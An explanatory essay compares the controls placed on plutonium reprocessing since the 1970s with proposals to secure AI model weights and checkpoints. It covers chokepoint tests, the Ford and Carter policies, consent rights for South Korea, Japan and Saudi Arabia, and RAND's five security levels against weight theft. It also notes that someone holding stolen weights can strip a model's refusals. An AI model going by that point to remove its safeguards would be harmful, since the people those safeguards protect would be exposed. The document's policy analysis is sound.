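# Nuclear reprocessing controls and the governance of AI model weights and checkpoints

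## How plutonium is separated from spent fuel and how model weights are made

Governments that want to limit the harm from a dual-use technology, one with both peaceful and harmful uses, have to decide which step of its production to control. Early controls burden many people with harmless purposes, while late controls may come after the dangerous product already exists in places governments cannot see. For nuclear weapons, governments have since the 1970s put much of their effort into controlling reprocessing, the chemical treatment of spent reactor fuel that separates plutonium and uranium from the radioactive waste. A comparable policy for artificial intelligence would control model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary software and hardware can run the model. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on how each product is made.

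### From reactor fuel to separated plutonium

Most power reactors run on uranium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. For an ordinary water-cooled reactor, enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between three and five percent, and the product is called low-enriched uranium. Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, so a power reactor makes plutonium as a by-product whether or not its owner intends it to.

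Operators remove fuel when it no longer performs well. This spent fuel contains leftover uranium, the new plutonium and a mixture of intensely radioactive fission products. In *Banning Plutonium Separation*, von Hippel and Takubo (2022) estimate that stored spent fuel around the world contains thousands of metric tons of plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent arms-control experts, published the study, which argues for an end to reprocessing.

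Plutonium in spent fuel is hard to get at because of the fuel's bulk, composition and radiation, according to the US National Academies' *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard*. Workers lift fuel out of a reactor in assemblies, bundles of rods that stay in one piece, and the Academies' panel used a 660 kg assembly as its example. The radiation is the larger obstacle. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror risks of nuclear fuel* gives the usual benchmark for what specialists call "self-protecting" fuel as 1,000 rads an hour at arm's length, enough to give a thief a lethal dose within 30 minutes.

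Sources disagree about how strong that protection is. *Nuclear Reprocessing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes reprocessing, describes plutonium in this form as nearly impossible to steal. The National Academies panel was more cautious. Fission products decay, so fuel that has been stored for decades protects itself less well than fuel fresh from the reactor, and the panel did not think the natural barriers of even typical spent fuel were enough without vaults, alarms and guards. It also rejected relying on security measures alone, because by that reasoning a finished weapon core in a good vault would count as safe.

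Before reprocessing, plutonium is held in a fuel assembly that weighs more than half a ton and that nobody can safely approach without shielding. Reprocessing removes the fission products, which emit most of the radiation. The separated plutonium is not highly radioactive, and plants store it as a concentrated powder, so its security depends almost wholly on walls, guards and records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, assumes that 8 kg is enough for a bomb and calls this amount a significant quantity. The first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, used 6 kg.

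Once separated, plutonium can be used in reactor fuel or in weapons. A fuel plant can blend it with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX. France replaces about 10 percent of the low-enriched uranium in its conventional reactors with MOX, which von Hippel and Takubo estimate costs ten times as much as the fuel it replaces. Because the same material can serve either purpose, stocks from civilian programmes worry arms-control specialists as much as military ones do. Of the roughly 550 tons of separated plutonium in the world, about 400 tons are civilian or surplus to military needs, enough for 50,000 bombs at 8 kg each.

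Nuclear power generation does not require reprocessing. Operators can leave spent fuel in air-cooled casks until a deep repository is ready, as they do in the United States. When von Hippel and Takubo wrote, China, France, India, Japan and Russia had continuing civilian reprocessing programmes, and the United Kingdom was about to end its own. Of these countries, only Japan had no nuclear weapons.

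A state can also build a bomb without spent fuel, by enriching uranium far beyond the level that power reactors need. The product is highly enriched uranium, which powered the Hiroshima bomb. This route requires neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant.

### From chips and data to a finished model

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a large network of simple calculating units, and each weight is the strength of a connection between two of them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages, beginning with data. Developers collect text, images and other material from across the internet, filter it and remove duplicates. They also need specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which they own or rent.

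Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing. Software shows the model billions or trillions of examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. For leading systems this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has a great deal of general knowledge but has not been specifically trained to answer questions or decline requests.

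In a smaller run, Arcee AI, an American company, trained an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with about 400 billion weights. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips with 17 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). The data came in three phases, each richer in mathematics and computer code than the one before. The run took 33 days, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*.

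Chips fail during runs of this size, so developers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, from which they can restart after a fault. Sirovatka and colleagues had recurrent faults on their newly installed chips and set an alarm to go off whenever three minutes passed without a completed training step. Developers also use checkpoints for testing. When the team taught its models to handle longer documents, it scored successive checkpoints to decide what to adjust next.

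People can run a checkpoint as a model even before training is finished. Arcee AI published one that, according to its model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the company saved after 10 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens and before any instruction tuning. The card warns that the checkpoint has not been aligned for safety or helpfulness. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that it already ranked among the best base models in the world. Atkins had a product to promote, but the company did consider the unfinished model worth releasing to researchers and to businesses that want to do their own tuning.

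After pretraining, developers tune the base model in a stage called post-training. They may train it further on worked examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, a method called reinforcement learning. Much of a chatbot's recognisable manner, including its refusals, comes from post-training. This stage can take far less compute than pretraining. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a comparatively small language model, lists roughly 235,000 GPU hours for pretraining and about 4,000 for post-training, which is less than 2 percent of the total of about 250,000.

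That share is not fixed, however. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 140,000 GPU hours for the reinforcement-learning stage of one version of Llama-Nemotron, a model that started from existing weights. That is more than half the GPU hours needed for all of EngGPT2, and on a faster type of chip. Bengio and colleagues also find that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Pre-training and post-training may therefore contribute to a model's abilities in proportions quite different from their shares of the training compute.

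One training run produces several sets of weights, rather than a single finished product like a can of plutonium powder. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* lists four from the same run: an early checkpoint, the base model at the end of pretraining, a lightly tuned chat model and a version with further training in step-by-step reasoning. Developers can also release a model before they finish training it. Arcee AI's announcement, *Trinity Large*, presented the chat model to the public while the company was still tuning it.

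The developer decides what to do with the final weights. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the file, run it and tune it further. Developers of closed-weight models such as Claude and GPT keep the file on their own servers or those of approved hosts. Customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receive only the outputs. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code that others would need to repeat the work. A developer can also use a model inside the company without releasing it in any form. This is called internal deployment, and it can begin as soon as the model is useful.

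### What weights cost to make and to copy

Arcee put the cost of developing four models over six months at $20 million, including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations, according to Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*. VentureBeat attributes the same sum to Trinity Large alone, which probably overstates the cost of that run.

Storing the weights costs far less than producing them. In the common 16-bit format, each weight takes up two bytes, so Trinity Large's 400 billion weights come to about 800 gigabytes and fit on a one-terabyte drive sold for home computers. If the drive costs $200, Arcee's $20 million effort cost 100,000 times as much. Even if only a quarter of that money went to Trinity Large, the ratio is still 25,000 to one.

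Developers include different things in their published training costs. The figure of $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, became famous as a sign of how cheap training had become. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists it alongside 2.788 million GPU hours, which works out at exactly $2 an hour. The figure therefore covers chip rental but not staff or failed experiments. The same is true of the €500,000 that *EngGPT2* reports, at €2 an hour. At the upper end, Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Storage costs do not rise nearly as fast.

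Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how large an open-weight file can get. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* puts the model at 2.8 trillion weights, and TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) reports that the download is 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight. In 16-bit format, the same model would take up about 5.6 terabytes. The largest files therefore need a bigger drive or two drives. Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips or GPU hours the main pretraining run took, so the kind of comparison that Arcee's figures allow isn't possible for Kimi K3.

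Anyone who copies a very large model needs substantial hardware to run it at a useful speed. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on a Chinese financial news site, calculates that just holding Kimi K3's weights in 16-bit form would take more than 70 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. By the same arithmetic, holding the compact download would take about 20. But this kind of hardware can be rented, and it is a small fraction of what the original training run required.

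### Four tests of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that all or nearly all routes to an outcome must pass through and that few actors can perform. Controls work best there because they can be strict while leaving the rest of the industry mostly alone. Four tests help assess how good a candidate chokepoint is. All are matters of degree, and a step can do well on one and badly on another.

**Few actors can perform the step.** The relevant group is everyone who could perform the step, which is larger than the group that does so now. Besides the few countries that reprocess civilian fuel, some states have stopped and others want to start. South Korea, for instance, has pressed the United States for the same right to reprocess that Japan has. Scarce equipment, scarce expertise, high cost or political pressure can keep the group small, although a change of government may undo the effect of political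 pressure.

**Outsiders can observe it.** An inspector or regulator must be able to detect the step, preferably before it is complete. Inspectors can spot a building or an equipment purchase more easily than they can measure exactly how much a facility produces, so a control that depends on exact quantities is harder to verify.

**The step is hard to bypass.** Reprocessing alone meets this criterion poorly because enrichment is another route to a bomb, so governments that want to prevent new nuclear arsenals have to watch both. A control that can be bypassed still has value if the alternative is slower, more expensive or easier to detect. The useful measure is how much time or money the alternative adds.

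A theft of plutonium is easier to contain than a theft of model weights. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the thief cannot turn it into 16 kg, and the authorities know what they are looking for once they notice the gap. Someone who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing, and anyone who has a copy can make more.

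## Why governments restricted reprocessing, and what came of it

For the first three decades of the nuclear age, American officials treated reprocessing as an ordinary part of making electricity. They trained foreign engineers to separate plutonium and wrote cooperation agreements assuming that reactor buyers would one day reuse the plutonium in their spent fuel. Between 1974 and 1978, the United States turned against reprocessing at home and abroad. A government that chose to control model weights, rather than particular uses of a model, would be making a similar choice, so it matters why the United States changed its policy and whether the change worked.

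### The argument about time

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids most of its members from making nuclear weapons and requires them to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections, measurements and records. It does not forbid them from separating or stockpiling plutonium.

Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, thought this omission could defeat the treaty's purpose. In *Spreading the Bomb Without Quite Breaking the Rules* (1976), he warned that many countries that had promised not to make bombs "can come within hours of a bomb without plainly violating their agreement". Designing a weapon and obtaining its other parts had always been easier than obtaining the nuclear material, and no cooperation agreement prevented the design work. A government could do that work while its civilian industry built up plutonium, and would then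 have little left to do when it decided to make weapons.

Safeguards do not solve this problem, because inspectors look for diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use. A state can leave its plutonium in a declared store until the last moment without diverting anything, so by the time inspectors have something to report, other governments may have only days or hours to respond. A state that holds only spent fuel would take longer, because it would have to separate the plutonium first. Wohlstetter compared this with the United States in the spring of 1947, when it was the only nuclear power but its bombs were in crates and it had no skilled teams to assemble them. In 1976, a state without nuclear weapons could lawfully get closer to exploding one than the United States had been in 1947.

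Wohlstetter argued that a government with no secret plan to build weapons could accumulate plutonium for honest commercial reasons and "make up its mind later". Its neighbours would not know what it would decide, so they would have more reason to build up their own stocks. The remedy was to make the accumulation itself a violation, even where inspectors could account for all the material.

The view that inspection alone is too weak predates the NPT. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It would have given an international authority a monopoly on every activity that could quickly lead to nuclear explosives, including plutonium separation. The Soviet Union rejected it, and governments then came to rely on accounting and inspection, which the plan had treated as unworkable.

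Wohlstetter conceded to sceptics that nearly all earlier forecasts of rapid spread had been wrong. In 1960, for example, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow claimed that a dozen or more states might need only six years to get the bomb. The forecasters had assumed that countries able to build weapons would do so, and had neglected alliances, security guarantees and the political consequences of a weapons programme. Wohlstetter therefore wanted the United States to offer its allies guarantees and better conventional arms while it restricted plutonium. Because these other factors also influenced countries' decisions, nobody can simply count the weapons programmes that never happened as successes of the restrictions.

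### From India's test to the 1978 Act

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. India had not signed the NPT and called the explosion peaceful. Wohlstetter wrote that American officials afterwards denied that India had violated anything except Canada's own understanding of the supply terms, and accused them of going to extraordinary lengths to hide the American contribution. The episode suggested that a promise of peaceful use did little to restrain a buyer once it had the plutonium.

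Commercial competition made the problem more urgent. French suppliers were offering reprocessing plants to South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan, and West Germany had agreed to supply Brazil with both reprocessing and enrichment. The main nuclear suppliers began meeting in London in April 1975, at American initiative. A. David Rossin, a nuclear engineer and former Energy Department official, recalls in an essay for PBS that the group was secret and that the United States pressed France and West Germany over all four deals. South Korea and Taiwan had given up their plans by 1976.

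The United States had to decide what to do with its own nearly finished reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. In a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, advisers told President Gerald Ford that reprocessing was useful but not crucial to nuclear power for the next 10 to 20 years. Five days before the 1976 election, Ford announced in his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976) that the country would no longer regard reprocessing as "a necessary and inevitable step" and would delay its commercial use. He also called on all nations to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years.

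The United States by then supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports, and Ford acknowledged in his statement that no single nation could control the spread of reprocessing. He therefore offered buyers incentives. Countries that gave up reprocessing and enrichment would get binding letters of intent for reactor fuel, and the IAEA would store surplus civilian plutonium under international control.

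After Ford lost the election, his successor went further. Carter (1977), in *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*, deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, refused federal money for Barnwell and continued the embargo on exports of reprocessing and enrichment equipment. Rossin, in the PBS essay, considers this a different policy from Ford's. Ford's wording left room to open Barnwell once officials had settled licensing and safeguards questions, whereas Carter's advisers wanted reprocessing to stop worldwide and hoped American restraint would persuade other countries. Carter also had domestic reasons. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002) describes his campaign opposition to reprocessing as a way to please environmentalists without alarming an industry that depended on ordinary reactors.

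Congress turned much of this into law with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The government already had to approve transfers of American material between countries for reprocessing. *At the Crossroads of the Plutonium Economy*, an article from when Congress was still debating the legislation, criticizes the agency in charge for approving these transfers with too little regard for the risk. Environmental groups petitioned the agency in the spring of 1977 to adopt formal rules.

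The Act allowed American nuclear exports to a state without nuclear weapons only if all of that state's nuclear facilities were under safeguards. It also required new cooperation agreements to give the United States a right of consent over reprocessing, and it made Wohlstetter's argument about time a legal test. When officials decide whether to let a state without nuclear weapons reprocess, they must give foremost consideration to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the state could turn the material into a bomb.

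The suppliers' group published its own guidelines in the same year, asking members to exercise restraint in selling reprocessing and enrichment plants. The guidelines do not ban such sales and are not legally binding. By then, France and West Germany had announced that they would approve no further exports of reprocessing plants, although West Germany stood by its contract with Brazil.

### How a consent right works

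A country that wants American reactors or fuel needs a 123 agreement, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs it. The agreement sets conditions on what American companies sell and on any plutonium that forms from American uranium or in an American reactor. The buyer may not reprocess any fuel the agreement covers without American consent.

The United States can give consent case by case, or in advance for a whole programme. A utility is unlikely to spend billions of dollars on a plant if officials in another country can refuse any load of fuel, so a government that wants a reprocessing industry needs advance consent.

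A consent right is narrower than a ban. The American agreement with South Korea restricts what South Korea may do with American materials and technology, but it does not prohibit reprocessing or enrichment, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* points out. South Korea could in principle build a plant without American help and use it only for fuel that had no American connection. Doing so would risk its fuel supply, its reactor trade and its relations with the United States, which protects it from North Korea. The consent right depends on these continuing needs and would be much weaker against a state that no longer needed its supplier.

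#### South Korea

In the 1970s South Korea's President Park Chung-hee, worried about North Korea and a possible withdrawal of American troops, explored a domestic nuclear weapons programme and sought sensitive technology from foreign suppliers. *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta, 2026) describes how the United States used continued technical cooperation as leverage. The two countries revised their nuclear cooperation agreement in 1974, and South Korea joined the NPT in 1975.

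By the time negotiations on a replacement began in 2010, South Korea was a major nuclear power producer and wanted advance consent for both enrichment and reprocessing. It argued that these would reduce its dependence on imported fuel, ease its shortage of spent fuel storage and help it sell reactors abroad. American officials worried about the example this would set for the region. They also wanted to preserve a 1992 declaration in which North and South Korea each renounced reprocessing and enrichment facilities, even though North Korea had repeatedly violated it.

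Robert Einhorn, the chief American negotiator, described the answer as "not now" rather than "no, never". The agreement that took effect in November 2015 created a high-level commission and drew on a ten-year joint study of spent fuel, which covered an electrochemical form of reprocessing called pyroprocessing. It set out how consent might later be given but granted none for commercial reprocessing. Orta judges that the two governments had postponed the hard question.

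#### Japan

Japan met much less resistance. In 1972 the United States authorised its own companies to sell Japan a reprocessing plant. Wohlstetter reports that Japan rejected the safeguards attached to the offer and bought from France instead, and that the United States did not object.

The plant, at Tokai, was almost ready when Carter took office. Japan needed American consent to run it because it would handle American-origin fuel, and the new policy gave Carter's officials strong reason to refuse. They compromised in September 1977 and let the plant process up to 99 tons of spent fuel over two years. Extensions followed. In 1988 a new agreement gave Japan advance consent for 30 years. The agreement has remained in force since that term ended in 2018, but either government can now end it with six months' notice.

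Japan now owns more than 40 tons of separated plutonium, enough for at least 5,000 bombs. Most of it is in Britain and France, where Japan used to send spent fuel for reprocessing. Japan has an excellent record with inspectors and has shown no sign of wanting weapons. But the timing argument applies regardless of a country's present intentions, and by its logic the policy should have prevented the Japanese stock.

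### Objections from other governments

Carter proposed an international study of alternatives to plutonium fuel. It became the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from October 1977 to February 1980 and involved more than 60 countries. American officials hoped it would show that reprocessing was unnecessary and that other ways of using fuel were safer.

The participants instead concluded that no technical arrangement of the fuel cycle could prevent proliferation by itself, because the decision to build weapons was mainly political. Managing the risk would require better safeguards and international institutions. Governments with large programmes, including France, Britain, West Germany and Japan, still regarded plutonium as a future fuel for breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume.

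Their position was stronger because the United States had resources that they lacked. Carter acknowledged in the 1977 statement that many countries saw nuclear power as their only real chance of depending less on foreign oil, whereas America had coal. A country with little coal or uranium would risk more by giving up plutonium.

American critics of reprocessing replied that fear of a uranium shortage rested on bad forecasts. In 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have 300 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985. By 1976 the government expected 145 gigawatts or less, which would need far less uranium. Wohlstetter calculated that even if separation were free, it would change the delivered cost of nuclear electricity by only one or two percent. The critics were right about the shortage, which did not arrive, and no country has built breeders in commercial numbers.

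Proliferation may well be political, in that politics decides whether a state wants a bomb. But the case for controlling separation is about what happens after that decision, when other governments need time to persuade, threaten or bargain. They have less time if the state already has a stock of plutonium, whatever its motives.

#### The charge of discrimination

Many governments objected less to the reasoning behind the restrictions than to their unequal application. The NPT already divides its members into five recognised nuclear-weapon states and everyone else, and in return it affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Countries that wanted to reprocess took this right to include reprocessing. Wohlstetter mocked that reading as a natural right to "Life, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Plutonium", but the treaty text does not exclude it. Restrictions on the technology seemed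 to add a second division, between countries that were allowed to produce their own fuel and countries that had to buy it.

The critics could cite the United States' own conduct. South Korea was already complaining in 1976 that the United States treated Japan differently. French officials noted that the American representative at the IAEA had approved the safeguards agreement for the Pakistani plant that the United States later wanted France to cancel. Between 1968 and 1976 the United States had also exported separated plutonium for research, sending 104 kg to Japan and 349 kg to West Germany, or about 13 and 44 significant quantities.

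Ford replied that countries that gave up sensitive plants would lose nothing, because suppliers would guarantee their fuel. Wohlstetter similarly proposed supplying low-enriched uranium at non-discriminatory prices to any state that renounced separation and enrichment and accepted safeguards everywhere. Carter added American self-restraint, so that the United States would not ask others to give up an industry it was building itself.

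These were reasonable answers, but each had a weakness. The fuel guarantee depended on the supplier's reliability, and in 1974 the United States had stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants were fully committed. Foreign customers began to build their own enrichment capacity, which Wohlstetter counted as a loss of American control. The self-restraint covered only civilian industry, and American military plants continued to separate plutonium for weapons.

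Later US decisions were still less even-handed, though there may be good reasons to treat countries differently. In 2010 the United States agreed on procedures for India to reprocess American-supplied fuel in dedicated plants under safeguards, even though India's test had prompted the change of policy and India has never joined the NPT. South Korea, an ally that joined the NPT in 1975, was still waiting for permission to reprocess. American officials had weighed alliances, trade and how far each programme had gone, and governments that started later or had less to offer got worse terms.

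### Policy or poor economics?

None of the four foreign sales that worried American officials in the mid-1970s led to a commercial reprocessing plant. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their projects under American pressure. France withdrew from the Pakistani contract in 1978, after which Pakistan pursued a bomb mainly through enrichment. Brazil never built the reprocessing plant included in its agreement with West Germany.

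South Korea is the best evidence that the policy worked. Its government had a security motive for plutonium, so the high price of recycled fuel might not have stopped it. Wohlstetter cites the cancellation as proof that suppliers had leverage when they chose to use it. But the United States had leverage mostly because it was South Korea's ally and creditor. Few countries depend on the United States as much, and a consent right alone would probably have achieved less.

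Financial problems had done much to stop commercial reprocessing in the United States before either president acted. General Electric spent $64 million on a plant in Morris, Illinois, and abandoned it without operating it. A plant at West Valley, New York, closed for modifications after about $30 million in sales, and its owner wanted to cancel $180 million of contracts because it expected to spend $600 million fulfilling them. Barnwell's owners had expected to spend about $50 million on their plant, but by 1976 they had spent $250 million, and finishing it might have brought the total to $1 billion.

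President Ronald Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no company opened a commercial reprocessing plant. Clements (2024), who directs SRS Watch, a group that campaigns against reprocessing, attributes this to financial and technical obstacles. Investors may also have feared that a later president would reverse the decision. If so, Carter's policy still had an effect after its repeal. The two explanations are hard to separate because Carter's policy had also changed the economics by withdrawing federal support from Barnwell and promising more enriched uranium.

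Events in other countries favour the economic explanation. Britain and France did not follow the American example while they expected reprocessing to be profitable. Britain approved a large new reprocessing plant in 1978, a year after Carter's statement, and France expanded its own industry. West Germany abandoned a half-built domestic plant in 1989, mainly because reprocessing in France was cheaper, and Britain ended its reprocessing in 2022 after foreign orders had dried up. Japan's large commercial plant at Rokkasho has been under construction since 1993, and by 2024 its owner had postponed completion 27 times, though not for lack of American consent.

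China, France, India and Russia still reprocess civilian fuel, and Japan intends to resume. Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have separated plutonium for weapons. North Korea did so after joining the NPT, which it later left. The United States had no consent right over North Korea's reprocessing because the country did not depend on American fuel.

The policy probably stopped or delayed a few plants in countries where they would have mattered most, but it had little effect on the large industrial programmes. It helped the policy that most utilities could save money by giving up reprocessing, since fresh uranium fuel was cheaper. Commercial pressure would work against a similar control on AI, because a developer that gives up a powerful set of model weights gives up its product.

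### South Korea and Saudi Arabia since 2025

The United States has since relaxed its position. After a summit in October 2025, the White House published a joint fact sheet in November stating that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. This pledge stops short of consent, and it must be consistent with American law and the existing 123 agreement, which runs until 2035 with a possible five-year extension. In the same document, the United States approved nuclear-powered submarines for South Korea. The fact sheet was part of a wider bargain that included $350 billion of Korean investment in the United States.

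South Korean and American officials opened talks in Seoul on 2 and 3 June 2026. Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, lists three options under discussion: a full revision of the 123 agreement, a partial amendment and new implementing rules. Allison Hooker, who led the American delegation, called the meeting a success, and the two sides agreed to speed up their work.

Seven weeks later, after negotiations under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia. De Guzman (2026), in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, reported that the agreement could open the way to uranium enrichment in the kingdom, which raises the same question of timing as reprocessing.

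The text went to Congress on 24 August. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), it provides a pathway to enrichment of up to 20 percent, possibly with American technology. It does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activity. The bilateral arrangement that takes its place appears to cover only sites where the two countries cooperate. Two side letters on implementation remain secret. The association, which opposes the terms, notes that Saudi officials have openly threatened to match any Iranian nuclear weapon.

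Other analysts would accept the agreement with precautions, and Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) makes that case. Supporters can point out that Saudi Arabia has other possible suppliers, and that a 30-year American presence brings some influence over what the Saudis build. Ford faced the same difficulty in 1976, because a supplier without a monopoly can either insist on strict terms and lose the sale or relax them and keep some control.

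When a supplier relaxes these controls for one buyer, other buyers notice. The United Arab Emirates renounced both enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, on the understanding that no other state in the region without nuclear weapons would get better terms. In South Korea, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) cited the Saudi agreement in demanding an upgrade of the country's own rights. South Korea has had the Additional Protocol in force since 2004, and Kim's *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean* (2026), written for the Korea Economic Institute, advises Seoul to use that difference from Saudi Arabia to its advantage.

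So far it has not helped. Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reported on 8 November that discussions on security cooperation had effectively stalled since the June meeting, which South Korea's National Security Office attributed to delays in the promised investments. Reprocessing had also become part of the investment dispute. In September, 김 (2026), in *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나*, reported that the two governments had postponed a $200 billion memorandum partly because they disagreed about a pyroprocessing project, which American negotiators wanted to link to the Korean investment.

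The Saudi agreement is further along, although its political conditions are unclear. The day after the signing, Trump said it would depend on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have normalised relations with Israel. The text contains no such condition, but ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) reported that the administration still insisted on it when it sent the agreement to Congress. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, predicts that the agreement will enter into force later that month and warns that the Democratic majorities elected in November could still obstruct its implementation. Enrichment would also have to wait for a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense in Saudi Arabia.

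## The case for controlling weights where they are made and stored

President Carter wanted fewer countries to separate plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI lets developers continue training powerful models but tries to keep the finished weights, and the checkpoints saved during training, on a small number of well-guarded machines. This is a milder approach, closer to guarding a plutonium store than to closing a reprocessing plant.

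Companies that sell access to closed-weight models can accept this kind of control more easily than a ban, because they already want to keep the weights from competitors. The dispute is mostly about how much security is enough and who should decide.

### The argument for guarding the file

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, sets out the argument. Reproducing a model through training takes chips, data and technical improvements, but someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, meaning its layout before training, and computers to run it on. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

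Few organisations can afford such a training run, so a regulator would have only a small number of companies to watch, whereas far more people could misuse a stolen copy.

Safeguards at release do little about a stolen copy. Developers can watch for dangerous requests, close accounts or withdraw a model, but only while customers reach it through the company's servers or an approved host. Refusals come from the weights, but anyone who has the file can remove them more easily than someone without it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives this as a reason for controlling exports of weights. A checkpoint saved before post-training may not refuse dangerous requests at all. A thief can also take a model before its release, so a developer that tests its public product thoroughly can still lose an untested version.

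Weights are also easier to guard than the other ingredients. Many researchers need to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, and an engineer can remember it. Much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights are a file, and most people who work with a model can use it without being able to read or copy that file.

Two years later, RAND returned to this contrast in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which studied how companies might protect the methods that make models better. These methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. The study supports the choice to control weights, but it also identifies a gap, because a competitor that learns a developer's methods could train a similar model for less money without access to the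 original weights.

The large size of weight files also helps defenders. A leading model can take up terabytes, and RAND's researchers expected this to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. If a developer's equipment let only one gigabyte a day leave the machines that hold the weights, copying out Arcee's Trinity Large, which is about 800 gigabytes, would take more than two years. Plutonium is harder to protect in this respect because the amount needed for a bomb is small.

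### RAND's five security levels

Whether model weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. They defined a security level (SL) for each group, with a list of protective measures that includes all those from the levels below.

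| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers with no particular target | Access controls, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
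| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful | A completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

Much of RAND's advice is to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. At SL2 it recommends gathering all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on knowing where the copies are. One forgotten and poorly protected copy can make good security on the others useless. At SL3 the developer must also reduce the number of people with authorised access, which lowers the risk from employees and from outsiders who pose as them.

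The experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought a cut of that size unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND suggested giving most staff a restricted interface that lets them run and study a model but not copy the file. The experts were just as divided over limits on how fast data can leave. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate work.

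Following the advice is difficult because developers have good reasons to make copies. They save checkpoints, give researchers models to experiment with, and serve customers from several data centres. Some also let other organisations run a model on their own premises. RAND warned that SL4 would require significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the lower levels.

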